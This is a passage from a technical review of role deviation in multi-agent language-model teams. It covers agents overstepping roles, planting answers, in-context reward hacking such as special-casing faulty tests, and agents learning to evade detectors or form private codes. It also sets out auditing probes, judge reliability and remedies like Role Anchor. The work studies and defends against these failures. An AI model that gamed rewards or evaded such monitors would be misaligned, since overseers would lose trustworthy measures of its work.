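Small models may be bad at following role prompts. In ChatDev, the overstepping rate was 35.8% for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and 55.9% for the smallest model that Yang and colleagues tested. The success of steering also fits this explanation. The steering vector comes from the role prompt's effect on the model, so the prompt was pushing the agent in a useful direction, but too weakly.

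Model size cannot fully explain this, however. Among the untrained maths tutors described earlier, the largest gave away the solution about twice as often as the smallest. A larger model may follow instructions better, but it is also better able to do the other agent's job.

In *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows*, Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2026) propose that when an orchestrator invents the roles for each task, all the agents pursue much the same goal, whatever their prompts. They argue that a model's earlier training leaves it with one generic utility, a general sense of which responses are good, and that a short role prompt often fails to displace it. For example, a verifier may solve the problem again because models have mostly learned to solve problems.

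They express this as Bayesian inference. Let θ be the goal that an agent's role calls for, and Y the evidence about that goal in its prompt and the conversation. The agent starts with a prior P(θ) from training and updates it:

P(θ | Y) is proportional to P(Y | θ) × P(θ).

The agent then takes the action with the highest expected utility under the updated probabilities. Suppose a verifier's prior puts 90% on "solve the problem" and 10% on "only check the solution". If its prompt is three times as likely under "only check" as under "solve the problem", the probability of "only check" rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the verifier still solves the problem, and would switch to only checking if the prompt were more than nine times as likely under "only check".

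### The stability theorem

Ye and colleagues' main theorem compares two agents with different roles. It assumes that:

- the agents' priors differ by at most ε₁, measured by total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any event;
- their likelihoods, the P(Y | θ) terms, differ by at most ε₂;
- the overall probability of the evidence is at least ζ for both roles.

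The updated probabilities then differ by at most

δ = κ(2ε₁ + ε₂),

where κ is proportional to 1/ζ. Ye and colleagues conclude that the agents choose different actions with a probability of at most δ. If their roles require different actions, they put the probability of misalignment at 1 − δ or more.

The bound on the updated probabilities is plausible, but the conclusion about actions does not follow. Suppose one agent assigns 51% to "solve" and 49% to "check", while the other assigns 49% and 51%. The two distributions are only 0.02 apart, but if each agent takes the action that looks best, one solves and the other checks every time. Similar probabilities lead to similar actions only if neither agent is close to the point where its preferred action changes, and the theorem does not assume this.

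Even if both agents take the same action, one of them may still be in its role. When a solver and a verifier both solve the problem, for example, only the verifier has left its role. The figure of 1 − δ could therefore apply only to the chance that at least one agent has left its role.

The theorem also assumes much of what it is meant to explain. Developers write different role prompts to give the agents different evidence, but the theorem assumes that both agents receive the same Y and that their likelihoods are close. It therefore describes what would happen if role prompts had little effect, and experiments are needed to test whether they do.

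Finally, weak evidence weakens the result, because a small ζ makes δ larger. The proof's closing remarks instead treat a small ζ as a reason for the agents to stay similar. If κ = 1/ζ and both ε₁ and ε₂ are 0.02, then δ is 0.12 when ζ is 0.5. When ζ is 0.05, δ is 1.2, which does not constrain a probability.

### Evidence for a shared goal

Ye and colleagues' most direct test used three agents on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The solver had to solve each problem, the verifier to check the solution without solving the problem again, and the reporter only to format the answer. GPT-4o judged whether each turn fitted the agent's role and how often two agents did functionally the same thing.

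| Team | Overlap between agents | Turns that fitted the role |
|---|---|---|
| Role prompts only | 58.3% | 34.2% |
| Feedback from the same model | 47.1% | 42.8% |
| Feedback from a separate trained model | 29.5% | 59.6% |

This is good evidence that agents with clearly different prompts can end up doing similar work, but it doesn't establish that they share a goal. Some agents must have left their roles in different ways, which suggests that poor instruction-following also played a part. If all three had always solved the problem, and each had taken the same number of turns, a third of the turns would have fitted their roles, which is close to the observed 34.2%, but the overlap would have been near 100% instead of 58.3%.

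The separate 4-billion-parameter model read the record of a run, identified the agent and step that went wrong, and suggested a new prompt. On AIME 2024, its feedback raised a GPT-4o team's score from 23.3% to 40.0%, a gain of five problems out of 30. Ye and colleagues attribute the gains to better role coordination, but most of their worked examples concern mistakes in facts or calculations. In a chemistry problem, the model flagged an agent for a statement that its own feedback described as factually correct.

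Another of their measures, the "decisive-error reduction", is meant to test the theory but matches the average rise in accuracy over four benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 7.1 percentage points with the separate model's feedback and by 1.3 with a generic message. Specific feedback therefore helped more, but the measure cannot show whether it restored an agent's role or corrected its arithmetic. One of the four scores is 35.0 in this comparison but 31.2 in the main results, and using the lower figure would reduce the 7.1-point rise to 6.1.

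Ye and colleagues say that their Bayesian model describes observable behaviour and makes no claim about what happens inside a language model, so a generic goal and a weak response to role prompts may be two descriptions of the same behaviour. The two descriptions still lead to different predictions about stronger models and about the direction in which agents deviate. Experiments that vary the model or the role prompt could test these predictions.

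### When a score changes behaviour without training

A reward can also influence a team of agents whose weights never change. When an agent reads a score or an error message and tries again, it may revise its work to satisfy that feedback instead of doing the task properly. Pan and colleagues (2024) and McKee-Reid and colleagues (2024) studied this early on under the name in-context reward hacking. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, links it to in-context reinforcement learning, in which a model adapts through context and feedback while its parameters stay fixed.

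Researchers still find the behaviour in newer models. *COBALT* (2026), a study of programs written over several turns, gave models feedback from faulty test cases. The models could edit only their own code, not the tests. Even the latest models often followed the incorrect feedback. If a faulty test expects 2 + 2 to equal 5, a model can pass by adding a special case for that input. Training on similar faulty examples reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

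The same process could teach agents to break their roles. If a planner splits a question properly but the team fails, the planner may put its own guess in the next sub-question when it tries again. If the answer is then correct, the planner has evidence that this works, at least while the conversation remains in its context.

Saved examples can carry the habit over to later tasks. In the earlier invented example, the team succeeded 25% of the time when the planner kept its role and 57% when it planted an answer. Suppose an untrained planner plants answers in 10% of runs, and the developer saves only the successful runs as examples for its prompt. About 20% of the saved runs will contain planting. If the planner copies the mix in its prompt and the developer repeats the process, the share rises to 37% in the second round and 57% in the third. Selecting runs by the team's score therefore has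 much the same effect as training, even though no weights are updated.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three routes to reward hacking: updating weights, selecting among outputs and revising lasting prompts. No route is always the most vulnerable, because the behaviour each one favours depends on where the scorer's error lies. A developer who calls a workflow "untrained" should therefore also check whether it uses a score to pick the best of several runs or to rewrite its prompts.

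In-context reward hacking probably doesn't explain most of the overstepping by ChatDev's CEO and CPO. Zhou and colleagues found that the two agents overstepped mainly while discussing the requirements, before the team had written any code to test. The code reviewer works later, so an auditor would need to check what feedback it had already seen.

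## Testing whether a gain came from the assigned roles

A team's score can rise during training because its agents have become better at their jobs or because one agent has taken over another's job. To tell which happened, a designer has to measure how well each agent keeps to its role before training starts, and keep measuring it from then on. For the planner and solver, the procedure would run as follows.

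1. Write the role as a statement that evidence could contradict. "The planner splits questions well" is too vague to test. "No sub-question names anything that the solver should find" is better, because an auditor can check it one sub-question at a time.
2. Confirm that the role prompt changes the untrained model's behaviour. Run the model with the role prompt, then with a neutral prompt that leaves out the role's limits, and compare the results. Cao and colleagues recommend redesigning the role prompt if it makes no meaningful difference.
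3. Record a baseline from the exact model that will enter reinforcement learning. Their reader followed swapped passages 27 points less often after reinforcement learning than just before it. Measured against the released model, before fine-tuning, the fall would look like only 7 points.
4. Run the probe at every checkpoint, beside the score, with the same prompts, questions and sampling settings. Save each agent's inputs as well as its outputs, because later tests may need to replay them.
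5. If the probe moves, find the cause before changing the prompt or the reward.

The second step needs enough questions to be informative. Before any training, the role prompt raised the reader's score by about 8 points over the neutral prompt. If that check used the reader's usual 176 test questions, the gap has a standard error of about 5 points and could be due to chance. Comparing the two prompts question by question might give a clearer answer.

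Once a probe's reading has changed, the designer can estimate how much of the gain depended on the deviation by retraining the team with its roles held in place. The decomposer's team gained 0.310 in accuracy without a role penalty and 0.057 with one, so about 82% of the gain disappeared. The published figure is 86% ± 19 points, averaged over three training runs. A penalty can also slow learning within the assigned roles, so this method may overestimate how much of the gain came from the deviation.

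Another check takes less compute because it needs no training. An auditor removes the planted names from the sub-questions, gives the edited sub-questions to the same solver and measures how far the score falls.

### What each kind of test can miss

| Test | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Swap an agent's input | Change a passage so that it implies another answer | Whether an agent that ignores the passage is remembering or guessing |
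| Remove an agent or its message | Hide the planner's sub-questions from the solver | Work that either agent could do alone, since removing one changes nothing |
| Replace a partner | Give the planner a stronger or weaker solver | Whether a lower score reflects a broken role or an unfamiliar partner |
| Search messages for the answer | Look for "Dodoma" in the sub-questions | Paraphrases and hints |
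| Ask a judge model | Have a model compare the transcript with the role | Anything the judge overlooks, including hidden codes |

Searching for the answer takes the least effort of any test, but it raises false alarms. If the question is whether Dodoma or Arusha is larger, any sensible split will name both cities and so contain the answer. The search should therefore ignore names that already appear in the question, and it is useless when the answer is yes or no.

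Replacing the solver is a good test when the planner may be planting answers. In the earlier invented example, an honest planner's team scores 0.25 with a solver that answers 25% of the sub-questions, and would score 0.50 with one that answers 50%. With a planner that plants answers, the team's score would rise from 0.57 to at most 0.60, provided that the new solver also copies what it receives. A score that barely changes when the solver improves suggests that the solver contributes little to it.

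Removal tests need a control, because a language model may give a different answer when it is run again. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), Canale and Soulis restore a failed run to the moment before a chosen action, replace the action and let the same agent continue five times. They then do the same with the original action and subtract its success rate from the replacement's. Suppose a team scored 55% in its recorded runs and 30% when an auditor reran them without the planner's message. If rerunning with the original message gives 50%, the message added 20 points, not the 25 obtained by comparing against the recorded runs.

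*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) makes a gentler change by resampling one step from the same model, then measures how the outcomes shift. This avoids giving the solver an unusually empty conversation, but it can miss a behavior that appears in every sample, such as a planner always including the answer in its output.

Any replay also depends on restoring the agent's environment correctly. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats deciding which reconstructed runs qualify for analysis as a separate problem. Canale and Soulis re-execute every earlier action and check that each result matches the record exactly. A team that uses live web pages may not be able to meet that standard.

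### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

A better way to catch hints is to test what a reader could work out from the message. The idea comes from research on explanations. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied models that answer a question and explain the answer in words. A useful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answer, but an explanation that just states the answer would also do this.

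Their observer is a second model, called the simulator. It tries to predict the answer from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An explanation "leaks" if the simulator succeeds with the explanation alone. For each example, the effect of the explanation is

effect = (1 if the simulator is right with both, otherwise 0) − (1 if it is right with the question alone, otherwise 0).

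The leakage-adjusted score, LAS, averages the effect separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then takes the mean of the two:

LAS = ½ × (average effect when leaking + average effect when not leaking).

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On a set of common-sense questions, one model's explanations let the simulator predict its answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 90.1% for explanations written by people. After the adjustment, the model's explanations had an LAS of −1.3 points and the human explanations had 14.7.

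An auditor can adapt this to a team by treating the planner's sub-questions as the explanation and the final answer as the thing to predict. Suppose that, of 200 sets of sub-questions, 120 leak the answer and raise the simulator's accuracy from 20% to 90%, while the other 80 raise it from 20% to 25%. The raw gain is 44 points and LAS is 37.5, which is still high because LAS gives the leaking and non-leaking groups equal weight. The auditor should therefore report the leak rate (60%) and the non-leaking gain (5 points) separately.

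Hase and colleagues do not regard leaking as a fault in an explanation, since about 85% of the human explanations for these questions leaked. In a team, leaking is a fault only if the role forbids it. The test works best with facts that the simulator cannot have memorised, because a strong model could answer "Dodoma" from two sub-questions about Kilimanjaro that do not leak it.

Three of the researchers checked the simulator by doing its task themselves on 600 examples. They found leaks in 428 examples, and the simulator missed 87 of those leaks, about a fifth. The simulator can also miss a planner that writes "the county in the third sentence of the passage". That phrase reveals nothing on its own, but the solver then only has to copy a word.

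A successor, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), uses counterfactual simulatability, which concerns whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. An explanation that only states the answer to one question helps little with the others. A similar test for a planner keeps its sub-questions and changes the facts in the passages. If the new passages put Imperial in a different county, "Which other county does #1 share a border with?" still leads to the right answer, but a sub-question that names Pecos County does not. Shuffling the sentences as well would expose a planner that only points to a position in the text.

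### Is the cause the reward or poor role-following?

These tests can establish that an agent has left its role, but finding out why takes comparisons between training runs.

| Comparison | Result that points to the reward | Result that points to poor role-following |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts before and after training | Deviation starts low and rises | Deviation is already high and changes little |
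| Different rewards, all else fixed | Deviation rises only when it earns more reward | Deviation is similar under every reward |
| Separate training with weak and strong partners | Deviation falls when the partner is strong | Deviation is similar with either partner |

To change only the reward, the designer must keep the starting weights, prompts, questions and number of updates the same. The tutor experiment came close to this by training a separate tutor at each penalty weight. A useful additional run would have a reward that planting cannot affect, such as one for correct formatting. If planting rises there too, training may be weakening the model's attention to its prompt, whatever the reward is for.

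The partner comparison requires training a new team for each partner, because the planner's behavior is fixed after training. Swapping the solver at that point can still show which agent does the work. In the invented example, a solver that answers 70% of sub-questions removes the planner's average incentive to plant. If teams trained with that solver plant as much as teams trained with one that answers 25%, the reward is probably not the main cause of the planting.

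Both causes can operate together, as they probably did in the tutor. It leaked solutions before training, which a clearer prompt might reduce, and it leaked three times as often after training with a reward that did not penalize leaking.

### How many messages to check

A probe that reads too few messages will miss a small change. Suppose a designer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in planted answers (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (its significance level). If the share rises from p₁ to p₂, the number of independent sub-questions needed at each checkpoint is roughly

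n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power.

| Rise in planted answers | Independent sub-questions per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 14% to 20% | About 610 |
| 14% to 30% | About 100 |
| 14% to 60% | About 14 |

The decomposer's full rise, from 14% to 60%, would thus have been obvious from a handful of questions. Catching the rise early, when the share was near 20%, would have taken more than 40 times as many sub-questions.

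Sub-questions from the same question are not independent, because a planner that plants a name in one often repeats it in the next. With m sub-questions per question and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number of sub-questions grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If m is 3 and ρ is 0.5, the factor is 2, so the designer needs about 1,220 sub-questions from about 407 questions. The decomposer's test set had 200 questions, which under the same assumptions is enough to reliably detect a rise from 14% to about 23%, but not to 20%. A simpler approach is to count the questions with at least one planted answer and treat each question as one observation.

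Repeated testing adds false alarms. When nothing has changed, ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so a designer should confirm a small rise on fresh questions. Extra questions also cannot replace extra training runs. A thousand sub-questions can measure one run precisely, but a run with another random seed might produce different behavior.

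### Can a model name the agent at fault?

Reading thousands of messages by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the agent that caused a failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built the Who&When benchmark from 184 failures in 127 agent teams. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. The labeling took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

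Later studies improved the logs and the judges. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded what each agent received as well as what it wrote. *CatchBench* (2026) tested eleven judge models. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran newer models on Who&When.

| Study | Judge and logs | Correct agent | Correct step |
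|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | GPT-4o, best method for each measure | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | An agent that searches complete logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| *CatchBench* | GPT-5.5 | Not given | 45.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, short logs | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, long logs | 82.1% | 35.7% |

Because the tests differ, the rows give only a rough measure of progress. Newer judges are clearly better, but they still miss the decisive step about half the time or more. Complete logs help a great deal. In the study by Chen and colleagues, step accuracy fell from 30% to 17% without the agents' inputs and the system description.

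A weak judge can still be useful when its judgments are combined across many runs. In the original study, all three methods were often wrong about single runs, but they correctly identified which agent in one team made the most decisive errors.

Failure attribution has a more basic limit when auditing roles, because it starts from a failed run. If the planner plants "Dodoma" and the team answers correctly, there is no failure to attribute. And when a solver keeps to its role but gets a sub-question wrong, a perfect judge will still name that solver. These tools can find the weakest agent in a team, but finding one that deviates from its role requires a judge that also reads successful runs and compares each message with its sender's role.

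### How far to trust a judge

Some high scores for judges come from shortcuts. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule that ignores the run's content and always names the last step as the decisive one was right 67% to 96% of the time. On failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay, the rule's accuracy fell to near chance. They recommend reporting how far a judge beats the best such rule. They also had one model judge whether runs had failed, and it classified 99% of them as failures.

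Fine-tuning a judge can make the problem worse. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined runs in which the agent's written reasoning happened to stop at the faulty step. Judges fine-tuned on these runs scored almost 100%. Adding plausible reasoning after the error lowered their scores by 31 to 99 points, but lowered the scores of judges without the fine-tuning by at most 9. A judge trained on examples of planted answers could similarly learn the style of the examples, so its designer should reword some messages without changing who did the work.

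Part of the difficulty is that a run may have no single decisive step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. Models disagree too. In *ReCast* (2026), all three judge models agreed on 766 of 1,496 failed runs, and a person had to decide 384. *ReplayRCA* avoids labels by giving credit for any single action that makes the failed run succeed. The best of its 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the control.

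An LLM judge is more reliable when the question is narrower. In the ChatDev study of overstepping, GPT-4o only had to decide whether an agent had done a teammate's work, and it nearly always agreed with people. An auditor should therefore give the judge one message and one clause of the role description at a time, then compare its verdicts with hand labels.

That comparison needs a reasonable number of real violations. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) checked a rule-based labeller against 27 hand-labelled cases and found 89% agreement, but only six of the cases were problematic, and the labeller caught three of them. It raised no false alarms on the 21 clean cases, though its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 13%.

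With enough hand labels, an auditor can correct for the judge's errors. If the judge catches a share d of planted answers and wrongly flags a share f of honest sub-questions, then

true share = (flagged share − f) ÷ (d − f).

If d = 0.8, f = 0.1 and the judge flags 19.8% of sub-questions, the estimated true share is 14%. The auditor should estimate d and f again at later checkpoints, as with the detector used to apply a penalty.

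### When the probe becomes part of the reward

If a designer who finds planted answers adds the probe to the reward, the agents train to satisfy the probe, so a better result on it is weaker evidence that they are keeping their roles. The role-clarity score in the ChatDev experiments had this weakness, and it rose sharply only when the researchers trained on it.

Hase and colleagues tried training on a version of their own measure. They rewarded an explanation for helping the simulator when it also had the question, and penalised it for helping the simulator alone:

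reward = α × P(answer, given question and explanation) − (1 − α) × P(answer, given explanation alone).

For one model, leakage on the common-sense questions fell from 85.6% to 75.2%. LAS improved slightly, but only one of four such experiments showed a statistically significant change in LAS. These experiments used a method that passes the simulator's error back through the explanation. Learning was unstable with REINFORCE, the algorithm that trained the decomposer, and the same model's LAS fell from −1.3 to −9.2.

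This reward would also favour a planner that writes "the county in the third sentence". The phrase is useless alone but reveals the answer once the solver has the passage, so it earns close to the maximum reward. If the simulator trains alongside the planner, the two could develop a private code. Hase and colleagues warn that joint training may make the models' use of language drift from people's.

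A designer who trains on one probe should keep a different kind of probe out of the reward. For example, the reward could penalise exact answers in sub-questions, while the auditor changes the facts in the passages and tests whether the same sub-questions still work. If the detector used in the reward flags planted answers in 5% of sub-questions, but 40% fail when the facts change, the planner has probably learned to evade the detector. The auditor should not use the second probe to choose between checkpoints either, because repeatedly keeping the best scorer also selects for agents that pass the test.

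## Correcting a deviation that training produced

A designer can correct a deviation that training produced by changing the training objective, the reward, the team's structure or the prompts. These remedies have different requirements and drawbacks.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Role Anchor, a penalty on changes in the role prompt's effect | Trainable weights, a good role prompt and a starting model that keeps its role | About a fifth more training time, and often some accuracy |
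| A penalty or ban on violations | A detector | Running the detector, and the risk that agents learn to evade it |
| A different team structure | Control over what each agent sees and when it trains | Possibly worse plans, or a larger partner to run |
| Recontextualization, which swaps prompts during training | Two versions of the prompt | Some loss of instruction-following |
| Checking and rewriting messages | A written contract for each role | More tokens and time on every run |

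Rewriting messages works on a trained team without further training. The other remedies usually require returning to a checkpoint from before the drift and training again.

### How Role Anchor works

Cao and colleagues designed Role Anchor and tested it on the decomposer and the reader. Before reinforcement learning, the method measures how the role prompt changes a model's predictions. During training, it penalises changes to that effect.

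A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Let p(v | role) be the probability of token v when the model has its role prompt, and p(v | neutral) the probability when a neutral prompt replaces it and the rest of the text stays the same. The role prompt's effect on the token is the log-ratio

u(v) = log p(v | role) − log p(v | neutral).

A positive value means that the role prompt makes the token more likely. Role Anchor takes the five tokens that the current model finds most likely and centres their effects by subtracting the average:

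ū(v) = u(v) − average of u over the candidate tokens.

A frozen copy of the starting model provides the same quantities for comparison. The loss at each position in the text is

L = average over the candidates of [ū(v) now − ū(v) at the start]².

Training then maximises the team's reward minus λL, where L is averaged over positions and λ sets the strength of the anchor. If several agents have roles, their losses are summed.

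Suppose the decomposer is choosing the next word of its second sub-question from three candidates. Under the neutral prompt, their probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 before and after training.

| Token | Role prompt, before | Role prompt, after | Centred effect, before | Centred effect, after | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "#1" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.27 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| "it" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.05 |
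| "Pecos" | 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.44 | −0.28 | 1.33 |

For "#1", the effect before training is log(0.6/0.2), or 1.10. The average of the three effects is −0.17, so the centred effect is 1.27. Training has halved the probability of the placeholder and quadrupled that of the planted name. The loss, which is the average squared difference, is about 0.75.

### What zero loss guarantees

Centring lets the model improve at its task without a penalty. If training changes the neutral predictions while the role prompt keeps favouring the same tokens by the same factors, all the log-ratios shift by the same constant. Subtracting the average removes this constant, which carries no information about the role.

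Cao and colleagues prove that the loss is zero exactly when the role prompt has the same effect on every token as it had in the starting model, apart from such a constant. In practice, the loss covers only five tokens at each position reached in training, so the guarantee applies only to those tokens at those positions.

An agent can deviate from its role even when the match is perfect. In the example, the role prompt originally multiplies the three neutral probabilities by 3, 1 and 0.2. Suppose training moves the neutral probabilities to 0.02, 0.03 and 0.95, and the role prompt applies the same factors. After rescaling to sum to 1, the role-prompted probabilities are about 0.21, 0.11 and 0.68. The probability of "Pecos" has risen from 10% to 68%, but the loss is zero because the factors have not changed.

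Without centring, the loss would be about 1.62. Centring protects ordinary learning, but it can also leave planting uncorrected if the model learns to plant under both prompts. A designer who uses Role Anchor still needs a separate role-fidelity probe.

### What it achieved

In the experiments, both agents stayed close to their starting behaviour. The table gives averages over three runs at epoch 9.

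| Measure | Without Role Anchor | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval team's accuracy | 0.447 | 0.380 |
| Reader's evidence-following accuracy | 0.589 | 0.869 |
| Decomposition team's accuracy | 0.550 | 0.297 |
| Share of sub-questions with planted answers | 0.596 | 0.143 |

The retrieval team's accuracy fell by 7 points, while its evidence-following rose by 28 points. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from honest refusals, which count as wrong answers.

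The decomposition team paid far more. By the earlier calculation, which divided one average gain by the other, about 82% of its gain vanished. Cao and colleagues got 86% ± 19 points because they calculated the lost share for each run and averaged the results. Three invented runs show how both figures can be correct:

| Run | Gain without the anchor | Gain with the anchor | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
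| First | 0.19 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Second | 0.32 | 0.02 | 94% |
| Third | 0.42 | 0.15 | 64% |
| Average | 0.310 | 0.057 | 86% |

Averaging the shares weights every run equally, while dividing the average gains gives more weight to runs with large gains. Here, the run with the largest gain lost the smallest share.

Three runs are too few to estimate the average share precisely. If the 19 points are a standard deviation, a 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 39% to above 100%. A share above 100% would mean that the anchored team finished less accurate than it started.

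### How strong the anchor should be

Cao and colleagues also varied λ. In the retrieval team, the weakest anchor (λ = 0.02) raised evidence-following from 0.75 to 0.90 and accuracy from 0.34 to 0.41. Stronger anchors lowered accuracy and brought little further benefit. The researchers suggest that mild enforcement can help when the passages are more reliable than the model's memory.

That is plausible, but the accuracy gain depends on the baseline. The unanchored team in the main experiment scored 0.447, so 0.41 is a loss by comparison. The two baselines differ by about 0.11, more than the 0.07 improvement. The rise in evidence-following is more reliable evidence because it appears against both baselines.

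In the decomposition team, planting fell almost steadily as the anchor strength λ increased. Accuracy dropped at intermediate values of λ and recovered to 0.35 at λ = 1. Cao and colleagues attribute the recovery to the decomposer finding a legitimate way to split questions, but chance may explain part of it, because the main experiment also used λ = 1 and reached only 0.297. If accuracy had reached 0.35 in the main experiment, the anchor would have removed about 65% of the average gain instead of 82%.

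### Did the anchor block drift or learning?

Cao and colleagues argue that the anchor steers training away from drift without suppressing learning in general. Their evidence is the similarity between successive updates to each model's weights. With the anchor, the average similarity fell from 0.36 to 0.07 for the decomposer and from 0.32 to 0.20 for the reader.

The "drift direction" is the average update during the epochs when the unanchored team drifted most. The unanchored updates had a similarity to this direction of 0.50 for the decomposer and 0.22 for the reader. For the anchored updates, the similarity was close to zero, at −0.06 for the decomposer and 0.006 for the reader.

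This comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers built the drift direction from the unanchored updates, so those updates were bound to resemble it. The direction also includes anything useful the agents learned in the same epochs, so an anchor that blocked both drift and useful learning would produce the same near-zero figures. A second unanchored run with a different random seed would show how much similarity to expect between separate runs.

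Role Anchor can penalise improvement. Suppose that after training, the role prompt gives "#1", "it" and "Pecos" probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and the neutral prompt's probabilities stay the same. The decomposer now keeps its role better, but the loss is about 0.21. Training rewards only text written under the role prompt, so a new skill may well appear under that prompt first, and Role Anchor would then penalise it.

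The anchored reader still became more accurate than its starting model, so the anchor did not stop all learning. Cao and colleagues argue that the decomposer had little to gain by legitimate means because the solver was weak. The 0.253 drop in accuracy therefore reflects drift plus an unknown amount of blocked learning.

Removing the planted names from the unanchored decomposer's sub-questions, as suggested earlier, would help separate the two. If the team's accuracy then fell to about 0.30, planting would explain nearly all the difference. If it stayed near 0.40, the decomposer had probably also learned something useful that the anchor prevented. The test needs a solver that was not trained on planted answers, because one that was may have learned only to copy them.

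### What Role Anchor needs

Role Anchor needs trainable weights, a frozen reference model, and token probabilities under both prompts, so it cannot train a model available only through a company's interface or a search program that assigns no probabilities to tokens. It added 18% to 22% to training time.

The anchor's effect also depends on how the two prompts differ. The decomposer's neutral prompt still asked for a split into sub-questions and explained the "#1" notation, but it left out the examples and the warning against planted answers. The anchor therefore mainly preserved the effect of the warning and examples. An instruction that appears in both prompts gets no direct protection, so the neutral prompt should leave out every limit that matters.

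Anchoring requires a starting model that already keeps its role, because the anchor preserves whatever effect the role prompt has at the start. For example, the anchored decomposer planted answers about as often after training as before. The reader was anchored to its fine-tuned version. The original model followed its evidence less often, so anchoring to it would have preserved a much weaker effect. An agent that starts out breaking its role should first be fine-tuned on examples of good behaviour.

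When the weights are closed, a designer can use the message controller built by Maliha and colleagues. On company workflows, it beat the best alternative by 6.5 points in a team of ten agents built on one model and by 9.6 points in the mixed team of 12. But the controller doesn't change what an agent has learned, so a planner trained to plant answers would keep proposing them, and the controller would have to catch and rewrite each one.

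### A price or a ban

A designer who can reliably detect role violations can penalize them in the reward, either by subtracting a fixed amount for each violation or by cancelling the whole reward when one occurs.

In the earlier invented example, planting on familiar questions earned 0.855 and keeping the role earned 0.25, so a penalty of 0.40 failed to stop planting even with a perfect detector. Suppose instead that any run flagged for planting earns zero, and that the detector catches 80% of planted runs and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. Planting on familiar questions then earns 0.2 × 0.855 = 0.17 on average, and keeping the role earns 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. This rule works here because the penalty grows with the reward that planting would have earned.

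The correction would fail if the detector caught less than about 74% of the planted runs. It would also fail on questions the solver can never answer, because an honest split gets no reward there and an undetected plant gets some. To prevent this, a flagged violation has to score below an honest failure. Zhou and colleagues, who trained the model that rewrites maths questions, subtracted 1 for a leak, so a leak reduced the score to 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

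Their detector can also catch paraphrases. A judge model measures the perplexity of the correct answer, which is lower when the answer is more predictable, after the original question and after the rewritten one. If the rewrite lowers the perplexity by more than a factor of five, the detector flags a leak. For "What is 1+1?", a harmless rewrite lowered it by a factor of only 1.17, because the answer was already predictable. A planner's legitimate split might also make an answer easier to predict, so a designer would need to reset the threshold using examples of legitimate splits.

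A penalty that is too small may do little. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), which trains models with hidden hints that will be unavailable later, tested a penalty of 0.1 each time a message used a word such as "hint" or "secret". The share of runs that leaked still rose during training and was only slightly lower than without the penalty. Task performance barely changed.

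### Two ways to train a tutor

The 2025 tutor was penalized for giving away solutions, but its main reward still made doing so worthwhile. Macina and colleagues changed both the penalty and the main reward in a method called Eduardo. They tested the student on a variant of the problem and hid the tutor's messages during the test, so only what the student had written could help. If a judge found that the tutor had made a factual error or given away the solution, the tutor received a fixed penalty instead of any reward for the student's progress.

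That reward was the student's improvement as a share of the possible improvement. A student who went from solving 40% of attempts to 70% would score 0.5, before a small discount for long messages. The researchers removed parts of the method in turn from a tutor with 4 billion parameters:

| Version | Student's gain on the new problem | Conversations in which the tutor handed over the solution |
|---|---|---|
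| Full method | 0.25 | 31% |
| Without the two bans | 0.23 | 61% |
| Tested on the same problem, not a variant | 0.23 | 47% |

The version without bans still gave away solutions in most conversations, even though doing so no longer raised the student's gain. The bans penalized this behavior, which no longer had an offsetting benefit, so the researchers did not have to balance a penalty against a reward and could use the same settings for models from 4 to 27 billion parameters.

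These figures come from one training run per version. A fourth version, which left the tutor's messages visible in the test, had a leak rate of 13%, but so many of its conversations were cut short that the figure is unreliable.

The bans did not eliminate the problem either. The 14-billion-parameter model handed over the solution in 98% of conversations before training and 32% after. The 27-billion-parameter model stayed at 9%, while the student's gain rose from 0.22 to 0.29. On the same test, the released 2025 tutor handed over the solution in 83% of conversations, far more than its designers had reported for tutors trained with a penalty. The new judge also counted leaving the student only a trivial step as handing over the solution, which may explain part of the gap.

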